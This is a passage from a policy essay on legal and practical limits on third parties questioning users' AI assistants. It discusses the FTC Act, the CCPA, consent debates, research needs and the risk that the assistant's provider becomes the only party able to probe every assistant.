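Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A company that told users its assistant worked only for them, then let outsiders question it, could be liable for deception. Unfairness is harder to show because it requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Making a message slightly more persuasive may not qualify.

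The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information, but it excludes aggregate consumer information. Like the GDPR, it therefore applies more readily to Ana's answer than to the total. Both US laws are aimed mainly at businesses, so a political campaign that ran its own survey might fall outside them.

### Who gains from strict limits

Limits on questions also affect people with good reasons to ask. A health agency, for example, might want to know which vaccination message people understand best. The field experiment described earlier, on whether assistants' memories improve their predictions, would require asking the same assistants many questions. A limit of one question a month would rule out that experiment unless participants could raise their own limits.

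Companies raise a broader version of this objection. BSA, a software industry group, argued in May 2026 that very narrow exemptions from cookie consent would add complexity and do significant harm. Euronews' *Las normas de protección de datos frenan despliegue de LLMs en Europa* (2026) cites a study that found data protection rules slow the rollout of language models in Europe. Check My Ads (2026), an advertising watchdog, took the opposite view in a letter to EU governments, calling it a "false solution" to reduce banners by allowing tracking without consent. The case for consent is stronger for covert probes than for counting visitors, because the user has no other way to find out about the test.

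The more serious objection is that strict limits on third parties would leave the assistant's provider as the only party able to question every assistant. The provider would have the same opportunity to tune messages or study a population, and may have a reason to do so. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI worked with the advertising company Criteo to test advertisements with some ChatGPT users in early 2026. An advertiser shut out by the device could buy the same service from the provider.

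This is a reason to apply the limits to the provider as well. Its questions could count against the user's budget and appear in the same public record as everyone else's, and approved researchers could have a separate allowance that the provider doesn't control. But the provider usually writes the software that counts the questions, so outsiders would need to inspect that software too.
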